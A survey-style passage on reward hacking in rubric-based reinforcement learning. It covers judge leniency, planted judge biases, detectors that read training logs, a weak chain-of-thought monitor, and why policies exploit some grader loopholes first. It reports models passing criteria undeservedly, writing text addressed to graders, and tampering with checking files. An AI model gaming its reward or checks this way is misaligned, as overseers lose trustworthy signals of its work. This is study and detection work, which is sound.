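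Two checkpoints of one policy can differ as much as two models do. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak judge, the policy's answers grew to about four times their original length. GPT-4o-mini may grade long answers less carefully, whatever made them long. The answers from the strong-judge run, which grew to 2.8 times their original length, would be a useful control. If GPT-4o-mini also became more lenient on those answers, length or style would probably be responsible, since that policy never received a reward from GPT-4o-mini.

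Even if a judge's leniency toward long answers explains the gap between its scores and the reference ratings, exploitation may still be involved, because training against that judge rewards length and pushes the policy toward longer answers.

### Why averages can move in opposite directions

Yang and colleagues' argument also relies on the judge being equally accurate on all criteria. Suppose a rubric has one criterion about tone and one about dosage, and the policy gets better on tone and worse on dosage by the same amount. The judge grades tone well and dosage poorly, while the reference rater does the opposite.

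| | True change | Judge's slope | Change in judge's score | Reference rater's slope | Change in reference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | +0.20 | 0.9 | +0.18 | 0.5 | +0.10 |
| Dosage | −0.20 | 0.5 | −0.10 | 0.9 | −0.18 |
| Average | 0 | | +0.04 | | −0.04 |

The raters' average scores move in opposite directions, although neither rater's error rates have changed on either criterion. Both raters score tone higher and dosage lower than before. If the policy had learned to fool the judge on dosage, the judge's dosage score would have risen while the reference rater's stayed flat or fell.

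The problem would remain even with a perfect reference rater, which would record no average change while the judge recorded a gain of 0.04. If dosage fell by 0.22 instead of 0.20, the perfect rater's average would fall by 0.01 and the judge's would rise by 0.035. Yang and colleagues' argument therefore holds for a single criterion, or for criteria that the judge grades equally well, but not for an average over criteria that it grades with differing accuracy.

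Whether this counts as hacking depends partly on the definition. Training favors the trade because the judge adds 0.18 for the better tone and deducts only 0.10 for the worse dosage, not because the judge has become easier to fool. This still meets Wang and colleagues' definition of hacking, since bias rises while true quality stays flat, but it calls for a different remedy. Developers would need a judge that grades dosage better, or a larger weight on dosage.

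Pooling prompts can mislead in a similar way. When Mahmoud and colleagues pooled all prompts and checkpoints, answers that met more criteria seemed to contain no more false claims than others, or even fewer. Hard prompts had both low rubric scores and many errors, which hid the relationship within each prompt. They therefore subtracted each prompt's average across checkpoints from its scores, and found that within a prompt, answers that met more criteria tended to contain more false claims. The same subtraction would help in tracking disagreement between raters, since some prompts are always harder to grade.

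### What the wrong passes have in common

Reading disputed passes can show whether a policy has found one particular trick. Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to do this for 53,447 cases from their four main runs in which the judge had newly passed a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and all the graders' explanations, then described in one sentence which requirement the judge had failed to enforce. A smaller model sorted these sentences into six types. The examples below are invented, and the shares for the second and fifth types were calculated by subtraction.

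| Failure | Type | Share | Criterion | What the answer offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion (36.0%) | A required part is missing | 32.9% | Names overwatering and explains how to test for it | Names overwatering |
| | Too few items | 3.1% | Lists three causes of yellow leaves | Lists two |
| Implicit content taken as explicit (34.6%) | The judge infers the claim | 17.9% | States that wet soil damages roots | Advises watering less |
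| | A reason or qualifier is missing | 16.6% | Recommends fertilizer and explains why nitrogen matters | Recommends fertilizer |
| Imprecise matching (29.4%) | A related concept replaces the right one | 8.3% | Recommends testing soil acidity | Recommends testing soil moisture |
| | Only the topic matches | 21.1% | States that old leaves turn yellow first | Discusses how leaves age |

Under the grading prompt, the judge had to fail a criterion if any part was unmet, so unclear instructions don't explain the largest group. The exception was lists introduced by phrases such as "for example", where one item is enough. A criterion that introduces required items with such a phrase would be likely to cause disputes.

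The mix of failures hardly changed during training. It was also similar in medicine and science and under both judges, even though GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many wrong passes as GPT-OSS-120B. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that training produces more of the same kinds of exploitation. If so, a monitor should count wrong passes rather than wait for a new kind of failure.

The method may account for some of this stability. GPT-5.4 had to leave out all subject matter and describe only the logical structure of each failure, which removes much of what could differ between medicine and science. The types also overlap, since a fertilizer recommendation without the required explanation could also be classified as a compound criterion with one part missing. And if a policy learned a specific trick, such as ending every answer with the same vague warning, the effects would be spread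 across several types. The classification therefore shows more about what judges tend to overlook than about what the policy learned.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested one of these weaknesses by editing answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HealthBench, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the newer GPT-5.4-mini. In both runs, the training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger models fell. In one exchange, a patient asked how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varied by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The answer only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gave it credit for asking.

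To see how often this happens, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had received credit during training. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each, one without the content the criterion required and one without generic statements irrelevant to it. The judges then graded both versions.

| Judge | Passes kept without required content | Passes kept without generic statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
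| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

GPT-4o-mini passed answers with the required content removed only 11 percentage points less often than answers with filler removed. The newer judge was more affected by the loss of required content but still passed most of the answers it had originally passed. These percentages probably overstate how often either judge ignores a deletion. Some of the original passes were undeserved, so those answers had little or no required content to remove, and GPT-5.5 may have left traces of the required content in others.

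The test also doesn't show that the policies learned to exploit the weakness. According to a stronger model, the judges gave credit for missing content throughout training, so they may have made this error just as often with the untrained policy. Repeating the deletions on answers from before training would help settle this, and no other rater would have to check the verdicts, since the analyst knows what is missing.

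### One-sided errors

In Yang and colleagues' runs, almost all of GPT-4o-mini's errors favored the policy. At step 600 in the runs with 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, the over-credit share ranged from 34.7% to 54.1%, while the under-credit share never exceeded 3.1%. This rules out random disagreement as the main source of the gap. But one-sided errors aren't evidence of exploitation on their own, because judges can be just as one-sided before any training.

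Mahmoud and colleagues compared seven candidate judges with their panel on an untrained policy's answers, and all seven over-credited more than they under-credited. The most extreme, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had an over-credit share of 37.1% in medicine and an under-credit share of 1.0%. That is about as lopsided as GPT-4o-mini after 600 steps of training in the other study. A high pass rate also limits under-credit, since a judge that passes 88% of criteria can wrongly fail at most 12%.

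Rearranging Yang and colleagues' figures shows how little the judge, GPT-4o-mini, was contributing. At step 600 of the largest medical run without dropout, the reference rater failed 51.3% of criteria. GPT-4o-mini passed 81% of those, compared with 95% of the criteria that the reference rater passed. Its verdict therefore depended only slightly on the reference rater's, with a slope of about 0.14, the difference between the two pass rates.

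By the same calculation, rubric dropout reduced over-credit in medicine mostly because the policy failed fewer criteria. Dropping half the criteria lowered the over-credit share from 41.5% to 37.9%, but GPT-4o-mini still passed about 80% of the criteria the reference rater failed, roughly the same rate as without dropout. In science, the over-credit share fell by 8.7 points, and roughly a third of that reduction came from the judge passing a smaller share of the criteria the reference rater failed. Yang and colleagues give this breakdown only for step 600, so it can't show how much of the leniency was there before training.

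### Which criteria suffer

If a policy learns shortcuts, it should lose the most on criteria that require real work. To check for this, Yang and colleagues grouped the criteria by the labels in their two benchmarks and compared the largest policies trained with and without dropout at step 600. The table gives the share of each kind of criterion that the reference rater marked as passed.

| Kind of criterion | Without dropout | With half the criteria dropped |
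|---|---|---|
| Medicine: awareness of context | 31.3% | 44.0% |
| Medicine: communication | 35.4% | 35.9% |
| Science: comparison | 41.9% | 55.9% |
| Science: limitations | 52.4% | 64.8% |
| Science: impact | 48.9% | 58.0% |
| Science: examples | 59.5% | 63.4% |
| Science: citations | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The differences are largest for criteria that require comparisons, limitations or attention to the patient's situation. Yang and colleagues conclude that dropout protects the demanding criteria, which they say deteriorate first under hacking, but a comparison at one late step can't show which criteria deteriorated first. The table also omits the judge's verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the judge was especially generous on these criteria.

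The medical result doesn't look robust, either. With the 4-billion-parameter policy, the pass rate for awareness of context was 34.0% without dropout and 34.5% with half the criteria dropped. In science, the comparison criteria gained 14 points with the larger policy but lost a point with the smaller one. The idea remains plausible, but testing it would require both raters' scores for each kind of criterion at every checkpoint, including the untrained policy.

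### Divergence within the judge's own scores

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, tracked groups of criteria throughout training, but used only the training judge's scores. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 600 steps on RubricHub prompts, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. They used GPT-5.4 to assign each criterion in the chat rubrics to one of five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning helpfulness, communication style, and safety.

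The total reward is a weighted average of the scores on these dimensions. If $W_d$ is the combined weight of the criteria in dimension $d$ and $r_d$ is the score on them, then

$$r = \sum_d \frac{W_d}{\sum_{d'} W_{d'}}\,r_d.$$

A policy can raise its total reward by sacrificing a dimension that carries little weight. If one dimension has 80% of the weight and another 20%, gaining 10 points on the first and losing 30 on the second raises the total by 2 points. In the chat run, the total reward kept rising while communication style stagnated. The score on criteria about conciseness, which make up a third of that dimension's weight, fell steadily. In the training answers, the policy was listing irrelevant or redundant material to satisfy more criteria.

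They also report declines in the whitened scores for factual reliability and communication style. Whitening removes from each dimension whatever the preceding dimensions predict by linear regression, so a whitened score can fall even when the original score doesn't. Suppose each point gained on the earlier dimensions normally goes with half a point on style. If those dimensions rise by 30 points and style doesn't change, the whitened style score falls by the equivalent of 15 points. The drop in conciseness is more convincing evidence because those scores fell without any such adjustment.

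This kind of divergence differs from disagreement with a reference rater. Here the judge correctly marks the answers down for getting wordier, but their total reward still rises. Tracking this takes almost no extra work, since the verdicts already exist. But it can't reveal undeserved passes, because those raise the judge's score on whichever dimension the policy exploits. A second rater is therefore most needed on the dimensions where the judge's score rises fastest.

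To stop the policy from sacrificing small dimensions, Xia and colleagues standardized the scores on each dimension within the group of answers to a prompt, then weighted all dimensions equally. They compared this method with ordinary rubric training and dropout, using averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Ordinary rubric reward | Better dropout setting | Balanced dimensions |
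|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2.0 (chat) | 61.75 | 67.41 | 69.54 | 72.46 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 60.65 | 79.56 | 81.76 | 83.16 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.36 | 40.71 | 44.95 | 49.70 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 34.59 | 53.76 | 55.54 | 55.68 |

The total rubric reward was nearly the same with and without balancing, so the gains did not come from slower training. Answers were shorter with balancing, averaging 4,496 instead of 5,180 in chat at step 600. It fits the explanation that balancing helped least in medicine, where the rubrics already spread their weight most evenly. The 9-point gain on GPQA Diamond is less certain than it looks because the benchmark has only 198 questions and the paper reports no spread across repeated runs.

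When Xia and colleagues averaged the dimension scores with equal weights but did not standardize them first, the chat result was 2.65 points below that of ordinary training. They attribute this to dimensions whose scores vary widely and so dominate the average.

Balancing can't help with qualities that no criterion covers, and each prompt's rubric covered only two to five dimensions. The chat experiments therefore added a reward model trained on preferences between whole answers, minus the part of its score that the rubric dimensions already predicted. This raised the late average on Arena-Hard to 79.58. The preference model alone reached 77.08, so most of the improvement over rubric training came from the preferences. Arena-Hard measures which answers a judge prefers, so it probably favors this approach.

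The science results also suggest that the collapse in Yang and colleagues' runs may not be general. Their 4-billion-parameter policy lost about 22 points on ResearchQA. Xia and colleagues' ordinary run used a policy of the same family and size, with the same rubric source, learning rate and number of steps, but its score fell only from 79.97 to 79.56. The runs differed in their training judge, the number of answers per prompt and how the benchmark was graded. Xia and colleagues' judge, GPT-4.1 mini, may have been harder to exploit than Yang and colleagues' judge, GPT-4o-mini.

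## Experiments with planted judge biases and known loopholes

With an ordinary judge, nobody knows in advance which mistakes a policy will exploit, so a growing gap between the judge's scores and the reference ratings could have several explanations. Experimenters can rule out most of them by planting a flaw in the judge. They then know which feature earns undeserved credit, so they can count how often it appears at each step and test whether a detector flags the exploit at the right time. But a planted flaw may be easier to find, or easier to see, than the ones policies exploited in the unmodified judges described above.

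### A judge with a known flaw

Wang and colleagues built a training environment of this kind called CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL). It uses a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model as two separate judges. One grades each answer against the rubric and gives a clean score between 0 and 1. The other ignores the rubric and checks for a single feature, such as a particular phrase. The reward is

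$$R = \text{clean score} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if not. An answer that earns half the rubric's credit and has the feature therefore gets the same reward as a perfect answer without it. By comparison, one criterion in an equally weighted rubric of 30 is worth 0.033.

The four features were certain words, a rigid layout, a friendly closing, and self-praise, where the answer says it meets the request. Wang and colleagues planted each feature in two tasks: medical conversations from HealthBench and instruction-following prompts from VerInstruct. All eight runs used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy.

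The clean score leaves out the bonus, but it still comes from a judge that the policy trains against, so the policy could also be exploiting that judge's ordinary flaws. As a check, two of the researchers graded answers from 24 randomly chosen training steps, and their scores differed from the clean score by 0.095 on average. This average doesn't show whether the judge was mostly too generous or whether its errors grew during training.

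CHERRL also adds the bonus outside the rubric, so the planted flaw never makes the judge wrongly pass a criterion. A reference rater comparing criterion verdicts would not see the bonus, and would see only a lower score if the rest of the answer got worse. A judge that passes one kind of criterion whenever the rewarded feature appears would test criterion-level monitoring more directly.

### Dating the onset

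Wang and colleagues combine two signals to determine when hacking begins. One is the reward gap, the average reward at a training step minus the average clean score. The reward is the clean score plus the bonus, so the gap is the average bonus, which equals half the share of answers that received it. A gap of 0.10 means one answer in five received the bonus.

The other signal is how common the feature is among high-scoring answers (those with a reward of at least 0.99). A text-matching rule written for each run identifies answers with the feature. Steps with fewer than 20 high-scoring answers are skipped. Both signals are averaged over five neighbouring steps to reduce noise.

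The onset is the earliest step at which both signals reach their thresholds. Any single pair of thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary, so Wang and colleagues try 12 pairs, combining gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with feature shares of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. They report the most common onset step, taking the earlier one in a tie, and the range of onsets across all 12 pairs.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset step | Range | Odds ratio |
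|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Friendly closing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Rigid layout | none | | |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Rigid layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Friendly closing | none | | |

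In five of the six runs with an onset, the reported step is the earliest of the 12 dates, so the reported onsets tend to be early. The rigid layout spread gradually, and the choice of thresholds can move its onset by 142 steps.

The two signals overlap more than they seem to, because an answer with the feature needs a clean score of only 0.49 to count as high-scoring, compared with 0.99 for an answer without it. The high-scoring group therefore fills with answers that have the feature long before the feature appears in most answers overall. Neither signal measures whether the clean score has stopped rising, although Wang and colleagues' definition of hacking requires true quality to stay flat or fall. The onset they report is best read as the point where the policy has clearly started to earn the bonus.

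Five of the researchers also labeled 120 answers from before, around and after the onset, without knowing which was which. Each pair of labelers agreed 85% of the time on average, so people can evidently recognize these features reliably. But the paper doesn't report whether the labels changed around the computed dates.

Policies trained with a bonus scored lower on the benchmark than the one trained without. Training on HealthBench without a bonus raised the policy's score there from 42.8 to 47.4. The score reached 44.4 with a bonus for certain words and 43.2 with one for friendly closings, both slightly above the untrained policy's score, but fell to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise. Self-praise did the most damage even though its onset came about 370 steps after the next latest, so an early onset doesn't indicate how harmful a shortcut will be.

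The policy trained on VerInstruct with a bonus for self-praise scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole answers, while the policy trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that this judge also favors self-praise. A reference rater with the same preference could also miss the reward hacking.

### Why some shortcuts appear early

Wang and colleagues propose that a policy finds a shortcut sooner if the feature it relies on tends to occur in good answers, because training then reinforces that feature along with everything else in those answers. They measure this association with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, counting an answer as good if its clean score is above 0.5. A ratio above 1 means that the feature is more common in good answers than in the others. For example, if 20% of good answers and 10% of the others contain a friendly closing, the odds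 are 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio is 2.25.

Within each task, runs with higher odds ratios had earlier onsets. But the three runs per task can be ordered in only six ways, so chance alone would produce the predicted order in both tasks about once in 36 tries.

Further runs with other bonus sizes don't support the link. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and write that the relationship held throughout. Their figures show otherwise:

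| Bonus | Odds ratio, words on HealthBench | Onset | Odds ratio, layout on VerInstruct | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 133 | 0.88 | 316 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 91 | 0.86 | 301 |
| 1.0 | 0.87 | 70 | 0.95 | 262 |

With bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the rigid layout had the higher odds ratio but a much later onset. If the ratio is measured over the first 30 steps, this reversal appears at all three bonus sizes. The comparison is across tasks, so a higher odds ratio might still go with earlier onset within each task, but these runs can't show that.

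The odds ratio also doesn't measure how often the feature occurs. A phrase found in 1% of good answers and 1% of bad ones has a ratio of 1, and so does a phrase found in 30% of each, but the policy will encounter the bonus for the second phrase far more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that rarity is the likely reason two of the eight runs showed no hacking.

### How fast a shortcut spreads

Most shortcuts spread quickly once found. In five of the six runs with an onset, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. In the HealthBench run that rewarded certain words, that share rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps, fewer than the 25 steps between ratings in Mahmoud and colleagues' study.

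The exception was the rigid layout on VerInstruct, which took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. Wang and colleagues think this was because the layout was harder to produce. When they asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the words 100% of the time, the friendly closing 99%, self-praise 95%, and the layout only 66%.

This run is also harder to interpret because the layout spread at about the same rate whatever the size of the bonus. It reached 20% of answers at step 171 with a bonus of 0.3 or 0.5, and at step 169 with 1.0. If the policy was learning to collect the bonus, tripling it should probably have changed the timing. GRPO's standardization could hide the effect if the bonus accounted for most of the variation in reward within each group of answers. Alternatively, the layout may have spread for reasons unrelated to the bonus, such as the clean judge also preferring structured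 answers. Wang and colleagues trained a policy without any bonus, and counting how often its answers used the layout would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Finding the onset in training logs

Because the onsets are known, CHERRL can also test detectors. Wang and colleagues built a detector that uses no reference ratings, a language-model agent that reads the training log. The log contains the step number, prompt, rubric, answer and total reward, but not the clean score or the bonus. The agent can open any step, run statistics on the text, write its own analysis code and keep notes on its hypotheses.

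In successful cases, it compares early answers with late ones, picks out a feature that has become common, and counts how often that feature appears at steps in between. It then searches more closely around the steps where the count rises. Comparing answers over time matters because a friendly closing looks normal in any single answer.

For comparison, they ran two simpler monitors and a general coding agent that was given the same logs. The simpler monitors read the policy's reasoning and answers at 16 evenly spaced steps, with three examples per step, and judged each step separately. One of the two also received the rewards.

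| Detector | Summed error over detected runs | Runs missed | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-reading agent (Qwen3.5-plus) | 120 steps | 0 of 6 | $0.05 |
| General coding agent (Qwen3.5-plus) | 198 steps | 0 of 6 | $0.06 |
| General coding agent (Claude Opus) | 274 steps | 0 of 6 | $1.56 |
| Fixed monitor | 217 steps | 3 of 6 | under $0.01 |
| Fixed monitor with rewards | 300 steps | 3 of 6 | under $0.01 |

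Both fixed monitors missed all three HealthBench runs. The log-reading agent was also more accurate on the three VerInstruct runs they did detect, where its errors totaled 102 steps. Of these, 82 came from the rigid layout, where its estimate still fell within the range of 301 to 443. The fixed monitors were also less consistent across repeated trials. On the same log, trials of the monitor without rewards typically differed from their average by about 160 steps, compared with about 8 for the agent.

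However, the fixed monitors had a much harder task because they were given only 48 answers per run, while the agent could examine any number. In a run of about 630 steps, their 16 evenly spaced checks were also about 40 steps apart. A fixed monitor that compared early and late answers side by side might close much of the gap with little extra compute, but Wang and colleagues didn't test one.

Further evidence suggests that reading a policy's reasoning is a weak way to catch reward hacking. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on three tasks with planted reward flaws, one of them a preference for answers from a particular model family. A monitor that read only the prompt and the reasoning flagged 18% of the outputs that exploited the flaw. The models mostly reasoned about the task as stated, even when their outputs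 exploited the flaw.

The log-reading agent's main untested weakness is false alarms. All six logs contained hacking, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have missed nothing. The two runs without an onset would have been an obvious way to test for false alarms. The agent also searched complete logs, in which the shortcut was obvious by the end, but during training it would have to recognize the shortcut from its first appearances. Its tools also include checks for known kinds of shortcut, and the same people designed the tools and planted the shortcuts.

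The agent sometimes identified when the hacking began but not what caused it. In the HealthBench run that rewarded self-praise, a version of the agent using a different model missed the start by one step but attributed the hacking to a formatting template. That would be accurate enough to decide when to stop training, but not to repair the judge.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

Real judges have many flaws, and a policy may never learn to exploit some of them. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from training policies on mathematics. The judge compared the policy's final answer with the correct one when a simple program couldn't confirm a match. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o re-graded answers to 1,000 training questions as a reference. Fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter judge made it more accurate, but after about 450 iterations of policy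 training its rewards diverged from GPT-4o's, and training eventually collapsed. Neither happened with the original, less accurate judge, even though it also accepted many meaningless answers when tested directly.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain the difference by how often the policy gets the chance to profit from each flaw. They define the exposure of a pattern as the rate $p$ at which the starting policy produces it, times the rate $a$ at which the judge wrongly accepts it. Multiplied by the 256 answers in each training step, this gives the expected number of undeserved rewards per step:

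$$\text{exposure} = 256\,p\,a.$$

A pattern that the judge nearly always accepts is harmless if the policy never produces it. The product $p\,a$ is the share of all answers that consist of the pattern and wrongly pass, so summing it over all kinds of wrong answer gives the over-credit share before training. Exposure breaks that share down by pattern.

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns of answers that contain no real work. Some are meaningless text, some are only assertions that the answer is correct, and some are written as instructions to the grader. The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that answered mathematics problems, and the judges compared its answers with the correct ones. A program the policy could not access supplied the true grades.

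This policy almost never produced the patterns on its own. They appeared in 19 of 174,760 answers, and three training runs from an ordinary starting policy showed no exploitation. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the behavior instead of the flaw, by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some with the patterns. They made three starting policies this way and varied the mix, so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one policy, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third.

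A policy can also pick up such habits by accident. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, trained models on number puzzles where a model could either solve the puzzle or tamper with the files that define and check it. When they trained eight models directly, two learned to tamper. They then fine-tuned the others on examples from a stronger model, keeping only those that passed the check. About 1.2% of these had passed by tampering. After further reinforcement learning, two of the fine-tuned models tampered in over 96% of cases, while another still almost never did. In smaller models fine-tuned on a fixed number of examples, tampering began earlier when a larger share of the examples contained it.

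### Measuring the rise from step 0

Every 10 steps, Lyu and colleagues had the policy answer 100 test problems twice. For each pattern, they calculated the share of these 200 answers that consisted of the pattern, were wrong, and were accepted by the judge. They considered exploitation to have begun when this share was at least 5 percentage points above its value at step 0 in two consecutive tests.

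Exploitation is measured as a rise from step 0 because fine-tuning has already taught the policy to produce the patterns. Suppose a pattern appears in 4% of the policy's answers and the judge accepts 90% of those. Accepted answers with the pattern then make up 3.6% of all answers before any reinforcement learning. With a fixed threshold of 5%, three more such answers out of 200 would count as exploitation, which could easily happen by chance. Measuring from step 0 raises the requirement to ten more out of 200, twice in a row.

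Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern exploited first had the highest exposure, which is its acceptance rate multiplied by how often the policy produced it. It had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of these runs, and the policy produced it most often in only 2. In 5 runs it ranked first on neither measure.

Exposure also explains why the more accurate judge in Huang and colleagues' study was exploited more often. Their fine-tuned judge had an accuracy of 0.979 on ordinary answers, compared with 0.933 for the original. But it accepted two of the patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, the fine-tuned judge led to exploitation from all three starting policies, and the original from one of them.

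The 12 runs aren't fully independent, because each starts from one of three fine-tuned policies. The patterns also differed greatly in how often they appeared in fine-tuning, which made it likely that frequency would matter. Acceptance rates alone predict whether a pattern is exploited at all nearly as well as exposure does. In the 24 runs of the main comparison, an exploited pattern had a higher exposure than an unexploited one 97.4% of the time, and a higher acceptance rate 93.7% of the time.

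A stricter test used six new starting policies, each fine-tuned on just two patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. Lyu and colleagues chose the pairs so that exposure disagreed with one of its two factors, and recorded their predictions before training. Three of the runs looked like this:

| Run | Pattern | Share of answers | Acceptance rate | Exposure | Exploited from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
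| 1 | A | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | step 60 |
| 1 | B | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | never |
| 2 | C | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | step 40 |
| 2 | D | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | step 50 |
| 3 | E | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | step 60 |
| 3 | F | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | never |

In all six runs, the policy exploited the pattern with the higher exposure first. Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the onset step was close to 281 divided by the exposure. In the new runs, exploitation began earlier, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, but still within the wide windows recorded in advance. The window for run 1 was steps 44 to 153.

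### Why hard prompts matter

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the untrained policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it solved five to seven times in eight, patterns with an exposure as high as 9.4 didn't spread. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in problem difficulty. In seven pairs, exploitation occurred only in the run on hard problems, and in the other five it occurred in neither run.

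GRPO's standardization offers an explanation. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight answers in a group, each accepted answer has the advantage

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

In a group of eight answers, a meaningless answer has an advantage of 2.5 when it is the only one accepted, but only 0.5 when it is one of six accepted. On hard problems, where few answers are accepted, an undeserved reward therefore pushes the policy much harder toward the behavior that earned it.

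Rejected answers also count, with a negative advantage. Taking both outcomes together, a pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's answers in general. Lyu and colleagues capture this in a second score,

$$\frac{p\,(a-q_0)}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}},$$

where $q_0$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts. Take a pattern with an acceptance rate of 61%. On hard problems, where $q_0$ is about 0.21, it gains. On easy problems where the judge accepts 65% of answers, it loses slightly, however often the policy produces it. This score separated exploited from unexploited patterns somewhat better than exposure did, although it was not among the study's planned tests. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources in different proportions, which might account for part of the effect.

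*SimHack* (2026) argues that the starting policy alone can't predict when hacking will begin, because several parts of the training setup affect how hacking develops. These results fit that claim, since the same starting policy led to exploitation with one judge but not another, and on hard problems but not easy ones.

The effect of difficulty is probably weaker with a rubric, because one wrongly passed criterion among thirty seldom makes an answer the only success in its group. The closest equivalent would be a prompt on which all the answers score about the same, so a single undeserved pass decides which one training favors.

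### After the first exploit

Exposure predicts only which pattern spreads first. In run 2 above, pattern D began to spread 10 steps after pattern C and had replaced it by step 300. Early on, the judge accepted about a fifth of all answers. Both patterns had acceptance rates well above that average, so the more frequent one, pattern C, spread first. Once pattern C made up most answers, the average rose toward pattern C's rate of 69%. Pattern C then had little advantage over the average answer, but pattern D, with a rate of 86%, still had one.

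Correcting a single flaw may not help for long, either. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues programmed the reward to reject whichever pattern the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited another pattern instead, and exploitation began only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. A developer who patches one shortcut should therefore keep comparing the judge's verdicts with the reference rater's, and look again at which wrong answers the current policy produces.

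Measuring exposure before training takes about 4,000 sampled answers, or 5% of what one of these runs generates, but it requires a list of patterns to look for. Lyu and colleagues had a list of patterns so crude that a length check would catch many of them. Undeserved passes on a rubric more often go to answers that do most of what a criterion asks. Estimating exposure to these would mean having a reference rater grade the starting policy's answers, then sorting the wrong passes by type, perhaps using the categories of Mahmoud and colleagues. It is unknown whether the most frequent type would be the one that grows during training. The mix of failures hardly changed during Mahmoud and colleagues' own runs, which gives some reason for doubt.

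## Human ratings as the reference

Most of the reference ratings so far came from other language models. A stronger model can grade thousands of criteria quickly, but its verdicts are a good reference only if a competent person would mostly agree with them. Researchers have checked this by having people grade some of the same answers.

### Whole answers before criteria

Human ratings were the usual reference before rubrics came into use. In the older method, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the policy trains against the reward model's scores. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, describes reward hacking as getting high scores from the reward model but low scores from human evaluators. Like earlier researchers, Meta's team found that penalizing the policy for moving too far from its starting point reduced it.

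The team trained five successive versions of the chat model and kept collecting human comparisons to improve the reward models. To check the reward models, three annotators rated answers to helpfulness and safety prompts on a 7-point scale. The reward models' scores were well calibrated against these ratings overall. The team also used a more general reward model, trained on public datasets, to watch for divergence. They saw none and suggested that the repeated updates may have helped prevent it.

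The second check is weaker than it sounds, because the main helpfulness model had also learned partly from public datasets and the two reward models probably missed some of the same flaws. The updates are a more convincing explanation. If one version of the policy learned a trick that people disliked, their next round of comparisons could teach the reward model to penalize it. A frozen rubric judge isn't corrected this way, so its developers have to look for the trick themselves.

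For the final evaluation, three people compared two models' answers to each of about 4,000 prompts. Their agreement, measured with Gwet's AC2, on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and was lowest when the two models were about equally good. The helpfulness reward model was also less accurate when the answers were close. It picked the answer people preferred 80.7% of the time when they considered it significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when the difference was negligible or they were unsure.

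Neighbouring checkpoints of one policy tend to write similar answers, so human preferences between them will often be little more than noise. Comparing checkpoints that are further apart should work better. Another option is to ask raters about one criterion at a time.

### How closely judges match experts

Mahmoud and colleagues tested their judges against expert labels. Medical and science experts marked about 3,200 criteria per domain as pass or fail, covering 100 prompts in each domain. The two training judges and the three panel members then graded the same answers with the grading prompt used in the training runs.

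The results are in macro-F1, a measure that gives passes and fails equal importance. For passes, precision is the share of the model's passes that the expert also passed, and recall is the share of the expert's passes that the model also passed. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The same calculation for fails gives a second F1, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. A model that marks everything as a pass gets an F1 of zero on fails, so its macro-F1 can't exceed 50%, even if the experts also passed nearly everything.

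| Grader | Role in the training study | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Weak training judge | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Strong training judge | 80.2 | 80.1 |
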